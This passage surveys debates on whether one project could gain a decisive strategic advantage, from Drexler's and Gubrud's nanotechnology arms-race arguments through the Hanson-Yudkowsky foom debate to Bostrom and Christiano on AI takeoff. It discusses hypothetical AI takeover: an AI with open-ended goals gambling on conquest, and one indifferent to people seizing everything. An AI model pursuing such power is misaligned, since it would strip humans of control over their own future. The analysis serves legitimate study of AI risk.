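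The limits also put pressure on the leader to use its advantage before a rival catches up. The leader's machines stop multiplying once they have used up the available materials, and a rival with similar resources reaches the same limit after a delay equal to the leader's head start.

### Drexler's decisive force

Drexler argued that a state that built the first assemblers could "rapidly create a decisive military force", if not overnight then faster than any state had before. Replication would make assemblers abundant within days, and they could copy existing weapons in much better materials. He imagined a rocket engine with less than a tenth of the mass of a metal one. The leader could also have product designs ready before anyone had built an assembler, because atoms are standard parts with well-understood behaviour. Drexler called this *design-ahead*.

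Drexler also thought the force would be useful for more than destruction. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but can't occupy or govern it. Tiny surveillance devices and artificial intelligence could do the work of soldiers, police and informers, so a state might seize a territory and govern it afterward, which American forces could not do reliably in Iraq after 2003. Drexler's scenario is therefore much closer to what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage than the American nuclear monopoly was.

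Copying removes only one cause of delay, however. As the debate about the Gulf War showed, an army must also reorganise around new weapons and learn to use them well. Design-ahead helps with the hardware, but nobody can fully test a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Drexler expected AI systems to act as designers, strategists and fighters, which might solve the training problem. His timetable for a decisive force would then depend on the leader achieving breakthroughs in nanotechnology and AI close together.

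### What he wanted the leading powers to do

Drexler rejected most of the policies he considered. A ban on research would fail, he argued, because inspectors could not find microscopic machines or hidden software. A secret American crash programme would probably leak, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. A balance of power would not hold either. Countries had kept a rough military balance in the past even when one lagged by several years, but with replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Even if rivals were perfectly equal, whoever attacked first would win, as with two gunmen who have their weapons drawn.

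He concluded that the cooperating democracies should stay far enough ahead to be careful, because they might panic if they feared losing the race. They would keep the first replicators in sealed laboratories and hide or destroy the records of how they had built them. They would then give the public *limited assemblers*, which make only approved products, so that other groups would have less reason to develop their own. Researchers could experiment freely using thumb-sized sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in.

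All of this was meant to allow time to develop *active shields*, automated defences that would hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. Drexler admitted that a dangerous replicator would be far easier to design than a shield against one, so there would be a period of danger. But he thought automated engineering systems might work a million times faster than human engineers. A leader with a one-year head start in using them could then put the equivalent of a million years of human design work into its shields.

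Drexler wanted the democracies to reassure their opponents meanwhile by working as openly as they could, inviting Soviet participation, and not threatening any government's control of its own territory. This policy is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the leader would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up, because a Soviet government that could never have its own assemblers would have good reason to feel threatened.

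The plan also depends on a long lead. Drexler wrote that the democracies were ahead in software and biotechnology and that he saw no reason they could not stay ahead. He did not estimate their lead in months or years.

### Gubrud on the price of being early

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland accepted that assemblers were probably possible within a few decades, but he doubted that one country would be the only one to have them for long.

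Gubrud argued that universities and companies all over the world were already doing the relevant research in electronics, chemistry and biotechnology, and that an assembler would become cheaper to develop as this shared knowledge improved. He expected the cost to be "a steep function of its earliness", so the United States would have to pay a great deal to be a few years ahead. Countries that couldn't afford an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would not be far behind.

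Gubrud gave no formula, but a simple one illustrates his argument. Suppose the cost of developing an assembler halves every H years. A state that wants to succeed L years earlier must then pay 2^(L/H) times as much. If H is one year, succeeding five years earlier costs 32 times as much, and a state with ten times its rival's budget can buy a lead of only about 3.3 years. If H is three years, the same budget buys a lead of about ten years. Gubrud's estimate of "at most a few years" therefore depends on how quickly public research makes the work cheaper, which he did not try to measure. If the leader kept its own discoveries secret, its rivals' costs would fall more slowly.

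A country that did get ahead would have those few years to choose whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from rising or face a rival with the same technology. Gubrud thought most governments would never reach that choice. Nuclear weapons would deter an attack until nanotechnology was very refined, and even then politicians would hesitate to risk attacking a country with a large arsenal. He doubted that a democracy would start an unprovoked war even against a big country that had lost its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the likely targets would hurry to catch up. He therefore expected several states to develop the technology at roughly the same time.

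In Gubrud's account, a lead of only a few years does not protect the rivals on its own, because a few years would be a long time if an arsenal took only a day to grow. Their nuclear weapons and the leader's reluctance to fight also protect them. He took seriously the possibility that nuclear deterrence would fail, because assemblers could dig deep shelters for whole populations and mass-produce interceptors, while insect-sized sabotage devices could quietly disable missiles. He thought that an advanced nanotechnic power could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 without retaliation.

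Gubrud replied that these scenarios assume a rival that does nothing. A country falling behind could hide its warheads better and build many more. By his estimate, China or India could have tens of thousands within about a decade, using only existing methods. So the leader's technology would have to mature faster than its rivals could expand and protect their arsenals. Gubrud thought this implausible, but he had no figures for how long it would take to refine the first crude assemblers. If they improved in months, a lead of two or three years might be enough.

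### The danger between equals

Gubrud was more worried about evenly matched rivals. He drew on nuclear deterrence theory, in which an arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first does. He argued that self-copying factories would make both unstable.

In a race between replicators, a side that starts one copying time late has half as many machines as its rival. A side that starts two copying times late, perhaps half an hour, has a quarter as many, and under Lanchester's square law it would be sixteen times weaker. Gubrud thought even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. A government therefore could not safely wait to find out whether its rival had begun.

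The race would slow when both sides ran short of materials, but by then their forces would be crowded together in the oceans and in orbit. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the defender's warning could travel no faster than light. As the number of machines grew, the nearest enemies would be closer and everyone would have less time to react. Swarms of sensors would also find missile submarines, which give a country much of its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack.

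Real rivals would not be exactly equal, and Gubrud thought this made matters worse. The weaker side might start building early and in secret. The stronger side, seeing a competitor grow quickly, might attack before it lost its advantage. He compared this with the years from the first Soviet bomb to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by which time ballistic missiles had cut warning times to minutes. The comparison only partly supports him, because the pressure to strike first was real in 1962 but both governments resisted it.

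Gubrud wanted governments to prevent the arms race through arms control, beginning with a ban on space weapons and continued nuclear disarmament, whereas Drexler wanted the democracies to win the race and build shields. In the long run, Gubrud thought, governments would need a single international security system. He was more optimistic than Drexler about inspection. He thought the greatest threat would be huge quantities of weapons and the facilities to make them, and that inspectors could confirm that neither existed. But by his own figures a country might build the weapons within a day, so a clean inspection would give little assurance that the country would still be unarmed a week later. He conceded that a weak agreement would probably collapse in a serious crisis.

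### Gubrud's objection to the Iraqi example

Gubrud thought that American planners had learned the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was outnumbered, a generation behind in technology, and had no allies and little industry of its own, so its defeat gave "no clue" to what would happen if the same weapons met a roughly equal force. He thought people often imagine that their own future weapons will work perfectly while the enemy fails to copy them, counter them or attack somewhere else.

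This is a good objection to using the Gulf War to forecast war between great powers, and Biddle's simulations support it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a generation's lead would be decisive. Gubrud accepted that a large enough lead in nanotechnology could disarm any rival. He and the people who cite the Gulf War disagree mainly about whether a major power would ever fall that far behind.

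### Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky"

Gubrud assumed that nanotechnology would replace much of world trade with local production. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this assumption as early as 1996 in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, arguing that physical production is only part of what an economy does, because firms must also invent products, retool for them and sell them.

Hanson (1999) developed the point in *Dreams of Autarky*, which he posted to a futurist mailing list on 9 September 1999 and later revised. (Autarky means self-sufficiency.) He reprinted parts of it in 2008, during a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who returned to the military scenario in his post "Total Nano Domination".

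Hanson argued that people who expect dramatic technological change also tend to expect too much independence. The modern world is rich because people, towns and countries specialise and trade, but futurists kept imagining space colonies, small factories or single computer programs that could manage almost alone. He suspected that human minds find these ideas natural because they evolved in small, self-sufficient tribes.

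He called the self-copying factory "genie" nanotechnology because it would turn a few standard chemicals into whatever anyone wished for. In the 2001 revision he put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP and the physical equipment for it at about 5 per cent. Control over atoms by itself promised to make only the equipment cheap. To make the rest cheap, the factory would need to handle its own quality control, waste and errors for any product design, which would take far better artificial intelligence than existed.

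Hanson made the same criticism of what he called a *local singularity*, in which one small group improves its technology so fast that it takes over the world. He accepted that growth might speed up again, as it had since the industrial revolution. The world economy had doubled roughly every fifteen years over the previous century, compared with every thousand years before industrialization. But he expected the world to grow together, because progress in each field depends on progress in others. Chip designers can solve harder problems each year partly because a richer world pays them to. To get far ahead, a small group would need a technology that was powerful enough to conquer the world and that could advance without outside help. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

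The story about tribal minds explains why people might believe in self-sufficient factories, but it doesn't show that the belief is wrong. The argument from trade is better, but it concerns efficiency. Hanson accepted that self-sufficiency was physically possible and asked whether people would find it worth the cost. A government preparing for war may accept costs that no company would, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

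The argument is also stronger against a laboratory than against a large country, which already contains much of the division of labour that Hanson described. A correspondent suggested that a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a major corporation, and more probably a large country. Hanson (1999) replied "Fair enough" in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* and said he had changed the essay. The first version referred to "one small group", and the revised one includes "a small country or large corporation".

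A few years later Hanson moved closer to Drexler's view. *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes a series of scenarios, each adding an assumption to the last. Factories might gain atomic precision, become general-purpose, move into or near people's homes, and grow so cheap that they usually stood idle. Only in the most radical scenario could a factory also copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson thought the milder scenarios more likely, but said that self-copying could give the first commercial or military power to achieve it a large, sudden and destabilising cost advantage.

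How suddenly the advantage arose would depend on the copying time, the length of the lead and whether designs were ready. Drexler considered similar factors. Hanson added that the size of the advantage would depend on costs just before the breakthrough. If gradual progress had already made factories cheap and general, the first self-copying one would change less. Drexler gives this possibility little weight in his book.

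### Molecular manufacturing today, and the case without it

No laboratory has announced a working assembler of the kind Drexler described, although his fifty-year timeframe does not end until 2036. He abandoned the idea of microscopic replicators that forage in the open and came to favour factories the size of a refrigerator. In 2003 he and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in print over whether assemblers could work. In the preface to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complained that molecular manufacturing had become "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States because the public had misread what he wrote about runaway replicators.

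Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, distinguishes the assembler Drexler described in 1986 from the broader idea of atomically precise manufacturing. It reports that Drexler considers his analysis of assemblers more uncertain than his analysis of the broader idea, and that the physicist Richard Jones has criticised the claim that assemblers could build almost anything.

The arms race argument depends on self-replicating machines, but they don't have to be microscopic. Gubrud noted that any fully automated production system could in principle build another one, and that advanced AI might create the same dangers without assemblers. In his view, people limit the scale of industry and war more than materials do, because they take twenty years to educate and they get tired. Software that replaced them could be copied as fast as factories could build computers to run it.

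Ordinary factories would copy themselves far more slowly than Drexler's replicators, so a lead of one day would hardly matter. A one-year lead would give an advantage of about 4,000 to 1 if robots and factories doubled in number every month, but 2 to 1 if they doubled every year. The leader would start with an existing industry, though, and ten doublings would multiply it about a thousandfold, which would take ten months at the faster rate and ten years at the slower one.

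Such factories would also depend on parts they could not make. Drexler pointed out that a self-copying system built with the technology of his day would need electronic chips, and that chip-making equipment was too bulky to include. Engineers in NASA-sponsored studies had proposed machines that made most of their own parts and imported the most sophisticated ones. Drexler thought this reliance on imported parts would help keep the machines under control. A state in an arms race could therefore multiply its factories only as fast as it could make or buy chips.

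## The 2008 debate on whether one project could outgrow the world

In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that no small group could get far ahead of the world, because every group depends on everyone else's progress. Nine years later, in November and December 2008, he debated the point with Eliezer Yudkowsky in posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky worked on AI theory at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit. They debated again in person in 2011. An e-book of the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), runs to about 700 pages.

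Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local jump in ability. He expected that an AI able to redesign itself would at some point pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-written program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that the economy would then grow much faster. They disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought one group might build each improvement on its own earlier ones and keep the benefits. Hanson thought most of what any group gained would come from outside it, so the world would speed up more or less together.

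### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good for improving one another, and it keeps its improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computing was going earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights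 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he explained it differently. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to k more, a chain that starts with one improvement contains 1 + k + k² + … improvements. The chain dies out after 1/(1 − k) improvements if k is below 1, and never stops if k is 1 or more. He thought that using computers to make better computers did not keep k above 1 for any single group.

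Neither man put numbers on this, but a simple example shows why they cared so much about trade. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 others across the whole economy, and a group makes a share s of those itself. Each improvement then leads to k = 1.5s more inside the group. If the group makes a tenth of them, k is 0.15, and one good idea leads to about 1.2 improvements inside the group, counting the original. If it makes four fifths of them, k is 1.2, and after 20 rounds the latest round is about 38 times as large as the first. The group can take off alone only if k is above 1, which requires it to make more than two thirds of the improvements itself.

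### "Total Nano Domination"

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to military power in the post "Total Nano Domination". He first asked why computing had given no country a lasting military lead, although engineers constantly use computers to design better computers. He answered that computer makers and programmers depend on one another. Engelbart would have had to buy chips from a company like Intel and electricity from a utility, so he could not have improved either himself.

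One reader objected that Britain's Colossus computers, which helped break German codes, had given the Allies a supreme advantage in the Second World War. That overstates what ten machines achieved, but codebreaking did matter. The example is weak evidence against Yudkowsky because the advantage didn't compound. Britain read German messages for the rest of the war, but it didn't use Colossus to build ever better computers faster than anyone else.

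A molecular factory of Drexler's kind would depend much less on suppliers because it could take raw materials from its surroundings and build its own solar cells. A group that owned one could therefore keep far more of the chain of improvements in-house. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build replicators, with one succeeding a week early. He cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead might seem decisive.

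He doubted that it would be. The leader would still have to design weapons, or tools for surveillance and government, and a week was probably too short for that unless somebody had already published tested designs. He pointed out that programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. He thought Drexler had been careful about everything except debugging, because Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects.

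Yudkowsky also thought that self-replication would develop gradually. Machines might make 25 per cent of their own parts, then 50, 90 and 99 per cent. A country with a fixed supply of bought parts could build twice as many machines if they made half their own parts, ten times as many at 90 per cent and a hundred times as many at 99 per cent. When the leader reached 100 per cent, its rivals would already have large numbers of nearly complete replicators, and they would still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky concluded that perhaps nobody would ever gain a "discontinuous military advantage", one that appears faster than rivals can notice and respond to it.

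He was not confident about this, and warned that any of the many details in his story could be wrong. He also wondered what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia would have replicators within a year. In that case, a country might act on the forecast before anyone had built the technology.

### What fifty minutes could be worth

Yudkowsky's scenario next had researchers automated as well as factories, using *emulations*, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would. He guessed that if molecular factories already existed, the first ems might run at ten thousand times human speed.

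At that speed, 50 minutes allow 500,000 minutes of thinking, or about 347 days. The table shows how much research time a lead provides at other speeds.

| Speed of the researchers | Research time in a 50-minute lead | Research time in a one-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of human speed | 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Human speed | 50 minutes | 1 day |
| 10,000 times human speed | 347 days | 27 years |
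| 1,000,000 times human speed | 95 years | 2,700 years |

Yudkowsky supposed that one state found a way to make its ems think 50 per cent faster, 50 minutes before anyone else did. Its ems would do 521 days of research in those 50 minutes, while rival ems did 347. He thought they might use the extra half-year of research to find two more improvements of the same size. The leader's ems would then run about 3.4 (1.5³) times as fast as at the start, while the ems of rivals who had just found the first improvement would run 1.5 times as fast. In the next 50 minutes, the leader's ems would do 3.2 years of research and the rivals' ems 1.4 years.

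His conclusion depends on those extra improvements. Under the earlier formula for the capability gap, a technology that doubles every two years at human speed would double about every 105 minutes at ten thousand times that speed. A 50-minute lead would then make the leader's technology only 1.4 times as good as its rival's, the same gap as a one-year lead at human speed. The leader pulls away only if each improvement helps it find the next one faster.

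One reader asked how much of research is thinking, since faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments or test runs. If a tenth of research time goes on work that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinkers make research only ten times faster, and they do about eight hours of ordinary research in 50 minutes. If the share is a hundredth, they do about three and a half days' worth. Yudkowsky had partly addressed this by assuming that molecular factories could rebuild equipment almost instantly, but he gave no reason to think that every experiment would become ten thousand times faster.

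He offered the scenario only as an illustration. He actually expected someone to use the enormously powerful computers that molecular factories would make possible to build a dangerous AI by brute force, and the world to end soon afterwards. His general claim was that races become less stable as a group takes over its own supply chain and then its own research. When an article reports a battery that is 50 per cent better, the reader may never hear of it again, because someone still has to build a factory and make it profitable. He imagined the same news in a world where every rival's weapons would include the new battery within five minutes. He admitted that such a world might stay peaceful, just as people had survived decades of nuclear missiles, which would have surprised the Victorians.

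### Hanson's case for shared growth

In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson wrote that he found it hardest to believe that an AI might double its ability in an hour. Everything else seemed to him to follow from a timescale "so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times". If ability doubles every hour, an AI with a one-week lead is 168 doublings ahead of its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead is an advantage of about 18 per cent, and the rival has time to respond. Hanson knew of no trend that pointed to hourly doubling, and most of the AI researchers he had talked to didn't expect it.

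Hanson argued from history instead. By his count, growth had sped up abruptly about four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have wiped out every other form of life on Earth, and humans later left other animals far behind, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours. He thought this was mainly because information had come to spread more easily. Chimpanzees could not copy human inventions, whereas other countries could copy British factories. So he expected the gains from the next transition to spread widely too.

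Four cases is a small sample, and only the last two involve human societies competing with one another. Yudkowsky also objected that all of Hanson's examples of fast technological growth came from human brains running at the same speed. People had invented writing and science but had never redesigned their own brains. He argued that an AI that rewrote itself would change the cause of the trend, so the trend would be a poor guide to what came next. Hanson himself put the chance that his series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

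In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson also considered how ems might arrive. He imagined dozens of groups trying to create them once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and he couldn't see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. Its first ems would be expensive, and making them cheap would take many small improvements. Regulation and reorganisation could delay sales by months or years. Secrets would leak throughout this period. The winner might make trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but Hanson did not expect the winner to take over the world.

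These figures are in some tension with Hanson's forecast that the economy would then double every week to every month. Monthly doubling would turn a one-year lead into an advantage of about 4,000 to 1, as with self-copying factories. His argument works only if most of the year rivals need to catch up passes while ems are still too expensive to change the economy.

Carl Shulman, who wrote about AI risk and joined in the comments, thought a government would not let it happen that way. He argued that any American or Chinese president who understood what ems could do would nationalise the company. The state would scan a few loyal experts, test copies of them exhaustively, and run millions of them at high speed. It could restore saved versions whenever the copies' loyalties began to drift. It could then automate its army, do billions of person-years of research, and extend its control to the rest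 of the planet. Shulman added that such projects can keep secrets when the people in them share the aim. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from the Nazis much better.

Hanson called these comments "crazy paranoid rants". He replied that companies would choose whom to scan based on skill and sanity, and that even twins fight, so copies of one person might not stay united. His reply answers Shulman only if companies keep control of the project, because a state that expected a military threat would choose people differently. Hanson agreed that an economically powerful Stalin might run such a project.

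Despite their disagreement, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought it mattered whether the hardware was ready before the last breakthrough. Hanson accepted that a group that made the breakthrough when computers could already run ems for far less than human wages could suddenly become enormously rich, and that it might gain an overwhelming military advantage if it thought it was in a war. Yudkowsky accepted that if the breakthrough came while computers were still slow, the first ems would give nobody a special advantage.

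### Whether announcing a contest starts a war

Hanson also worried that people would bring about the contest they feared. In "Total Tech Wars" he argued that anyone can describe a new technology as a war, because some people gain more from it than others. Once a substantial group believes that the other side wants total victory, it stops sharing, suppresses dissent at home and races to get the technology first. Its opponents then have to do the same. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

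Yudkowsky answered that the danger depended on how steeply technology advanced. On a smooth path, nobody could dominate, even if everyone kept secrets. On a steeper path, where he placed nanotechnology, one group would pull ahead if the others didn't share, but sharing would prevent it. He thought Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy was possible only on this path. On a path with upward cliffs, where he placed AI, someone would have the option of taking over no matter what they had shared before.

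On a smooth path nobody can take over the world, but war is still possible because a government may attack if it wrongly believes a rival is about to take over. Von Neumann recommended bombing the Soviet Union because he expected a war that never came.

Yudkowsky set out his position more fully in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a single group the option of becoming a singleton, in Bostrom's sense. He insisted that this was a fact about the technology and implied nothing about how the group would use the option. An AI with no concern for people would take everything, including the atoms in their bodies, but one with better goals might leave them free to live as they liked. He also asked Hanson to imagine what he would do if the scenario were true, so that Hanson wouldn't reject it just because it was horrible.

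Yudkowsky thought the alternative to a singleton was worse, because many independent powers able to destroy one another would waste their resources on defence and on racing to seize what was left. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he wanted ems to set up a common constitution under majority control. One reader replied that absolute power terrified him whoever held it, and that somebody would eventually seize it.

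Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted its assumptions. But announcing that you are building an AI that will take over the world sounded to him like "a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky protested that he was only writing a computer program and still shopped at the supermarket. Hanson compared this to a human who plans to step on an ant and has badly underestimated what the ant can do. If AI can't easily take over the world, people who announce that theirs will may start a serious conflict without gaining any advantage.

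Hanson makes the better case, because rivals respond to what they believe and nobody in 2008 could show them which path AI was on. But if the cliffs are real, governments that follow his advice and avoid discussing them will have no agreement in place when someone reaches one. Yudkowsky wanted people to consider binding treaties in advance.

### How the predictions have fared

In 2023 a blogger went back through the debate and scored the predictions that fifteen years of progress had tested.

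| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Better forecast, in the blogger's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would typing millions of facts into a database, as the Cyc project did, lead to AI? | No | It looked promising | Yudkowsky |
| Would emulations arrive before other human-level AI? | Probably not | Probably | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
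| Would an improvement to one AI help to improve others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Would progress depend more on new designs or on computing power? | Designs | Computing power | Hanson |

The blogger gave Hanson a slight lead overall and left other predictions undecided. Yudkowsky had thought AI could do without most accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 without studying human games, supported this view, but language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, did not.

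Some readers disputed the result on sharing. Developers usually train a new model from scratch, and merging two models tends to work only if they began as copies of the same one. Knowledge does spread in other ways, however. Most developers now use variants of one published design, the transformer, and by 2023 hobbyists were improving small models by training them on the answers of GPT-4, a much stronger one. (This is called *distillation*.)

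Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same years. He thought reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued, because quite simple programs had become generally capable and had improved quickly with more computing power. He has a point about speed, but fast growth need not be local. When a company improves its AI by buying more computers, rivals with the money can do the same.

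The record so far favours Hanson on whether growth is local. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one. If so, a small team could have done the work in secret, without suppliers or customers. Instead, the computing power used in leading AI projects doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. Developers on that scale need other people's chips and electricity, and they sell their products to pay for them. Several companies have also stayed near the front, as Hanson expected if ideas leaked and improvements carried over from one system to another. But people did almost all the research in these years, and Yudkowsky expected the decisive jump only after AI systems took it over.

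A leader could still benefit if computing is expensive. Hanson himself listed unequal resources first among the things that let one competitor pull away from the rest. A state that controlled most of the best chips might keep its lead even after rivals had learned exactly how its AI worked, just as Soviet physicists with stolen bomb designs still had to find uranium.

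## Decisive strategic advantage and its critics, 2014 to 2021

Hanson thought the idea of a sudden takeover depended on one group improving faster than its rivals could react. Nick Bostrom built his own analysis around that comparison in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. He compared the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, with the usual lag between the leader in a technology race and its nearest rival.

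If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, perhaps without any of them ever getting far ahead. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

### How far behind second place usually is

To estimate the lag, Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that both superpowers considered important during the Cold War.

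| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
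| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb evidently run to the Soviet test of 1955, not the one of 1953.)

Bostrom concluded that lags typically last a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But all six cases are races between two superpowers that were both trying very hard. The third country usually succeeded several years later, and in human spaceflight 42 years later. A leader whose rivals don't understand the stakes might therefore keep its lead longer than the lags in the table.

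Followers used to take much longer to catch up with technology leaders. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years. Bostrom thought better communications and surveillance might shorten these lags further but would not eliminate them, because some projects have better staff or better luck. He suggested that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison to AI, since nobody has to build a factory to use them. British government cryptographers knew the two main ideas behind public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

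Even if two projects go through the takeoff together, they may not finish close together. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff with the leader six months ahead. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. After that point, which he called the *crossover*, the AI does most of the work and reaches strong superintelligence in three months. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

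He also gave a simple equation, in which capability I grows at a rate equal to the effort O that goes into improving the system, divided by R, the difficulty of improving it:

dI/dt = O/R

In one of Bostrom's examples, R falls as the system becomes more capable. While people do all the work, capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as people do, and its contribution keeps growing. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level in just under 18 months. Bostrom didn't calculate what happens to a rival in this example, but we can use the same equation to do so for one that is six months behind.

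| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's capability divided by its rival's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 7.9 |
| just under 18 | about 260 |

The lead stays at six months. The explosion at the end comes from assuming that improvement keeps getting easier. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work, growth is merely exponential, and with a six-month lead the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. Bostrom offered these curves as illustrations and wrote that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to improve a human-level AI.

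He also considered whether the leader's ideas would spread. Followers usually benefit from copying the leader, but a rival might fall so far behind that it could no longer understand or use what the leader was doing. An AI running its own project would also have no unhappy employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

### Why an AI might use an advantage that the United States did not

Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage for some years after 1945, or could have acquired one. The Harmon committee's doubts make that questionable, but he was mainly interested in why a leader might hold back.

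He described two ways the Americans could have tried to create a singleton. They could have built up their arsenal and threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, or they could have used their nuclear monopoly to bargain for a strong international authority. They tried something like the second in 1946 with the Baruch Plan. The United States would have handed nuclear technology to a United Nations agency, and no great power could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

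Bostrom listed several things that restrain governments but might not restrain an AI. A state will not normally gamble all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much, because the extra territory is worth less to it than what it already has. An AI with open-ended goals might accept that gamble. People also follow moral rules and social roles, and they know that revolutions rarely turn out as promised. A superintelligent AI might have no such rules and might see the consequences more clearly.

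Conspirators must also worry about each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on, so each conspirator has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A unified AI would not face this problem, but millions of copies working in different places might not count as unified.

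The last restraint is the harm that conquest would cause, and here the argument applies to governments as well. Conquering the world with atomic bombs would have been monstrous even while the United States had a monopoly on them. Bostrom asked his readers to imagine a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to lay down their arms. Such a country would be much more tempted to act. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore poor evidence of how a leader with much less harmful methods would behave, whether or not that leader is human.

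### Christiano's objection from size and continuity

Christiano raised an economic objection in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. The group will usually sell or lease the technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

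A reader answered that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, because it could aim at a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others made. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. He saw one way around this objection. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research mattered far more than anything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources at the old prices might hold 90 per cent at the new ones.

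Grace added that a powerful AI doesn't have to act as a single power. If a company sells copies, its AI may do most of the world's work on behalf of thousands of owners with different aims. She thought circumstances would usually make it obvious whether to sell the AI or hoard it. A lone inventor of writing, for example, would have been foolish to keep it secret and try to seize power with it.

In 2018 Christiano extended the argument in "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it everywhere. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, the world is already changing very quickly by the time the most powerful systems arrive, and those systems have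 many rivals that are nearly as good.

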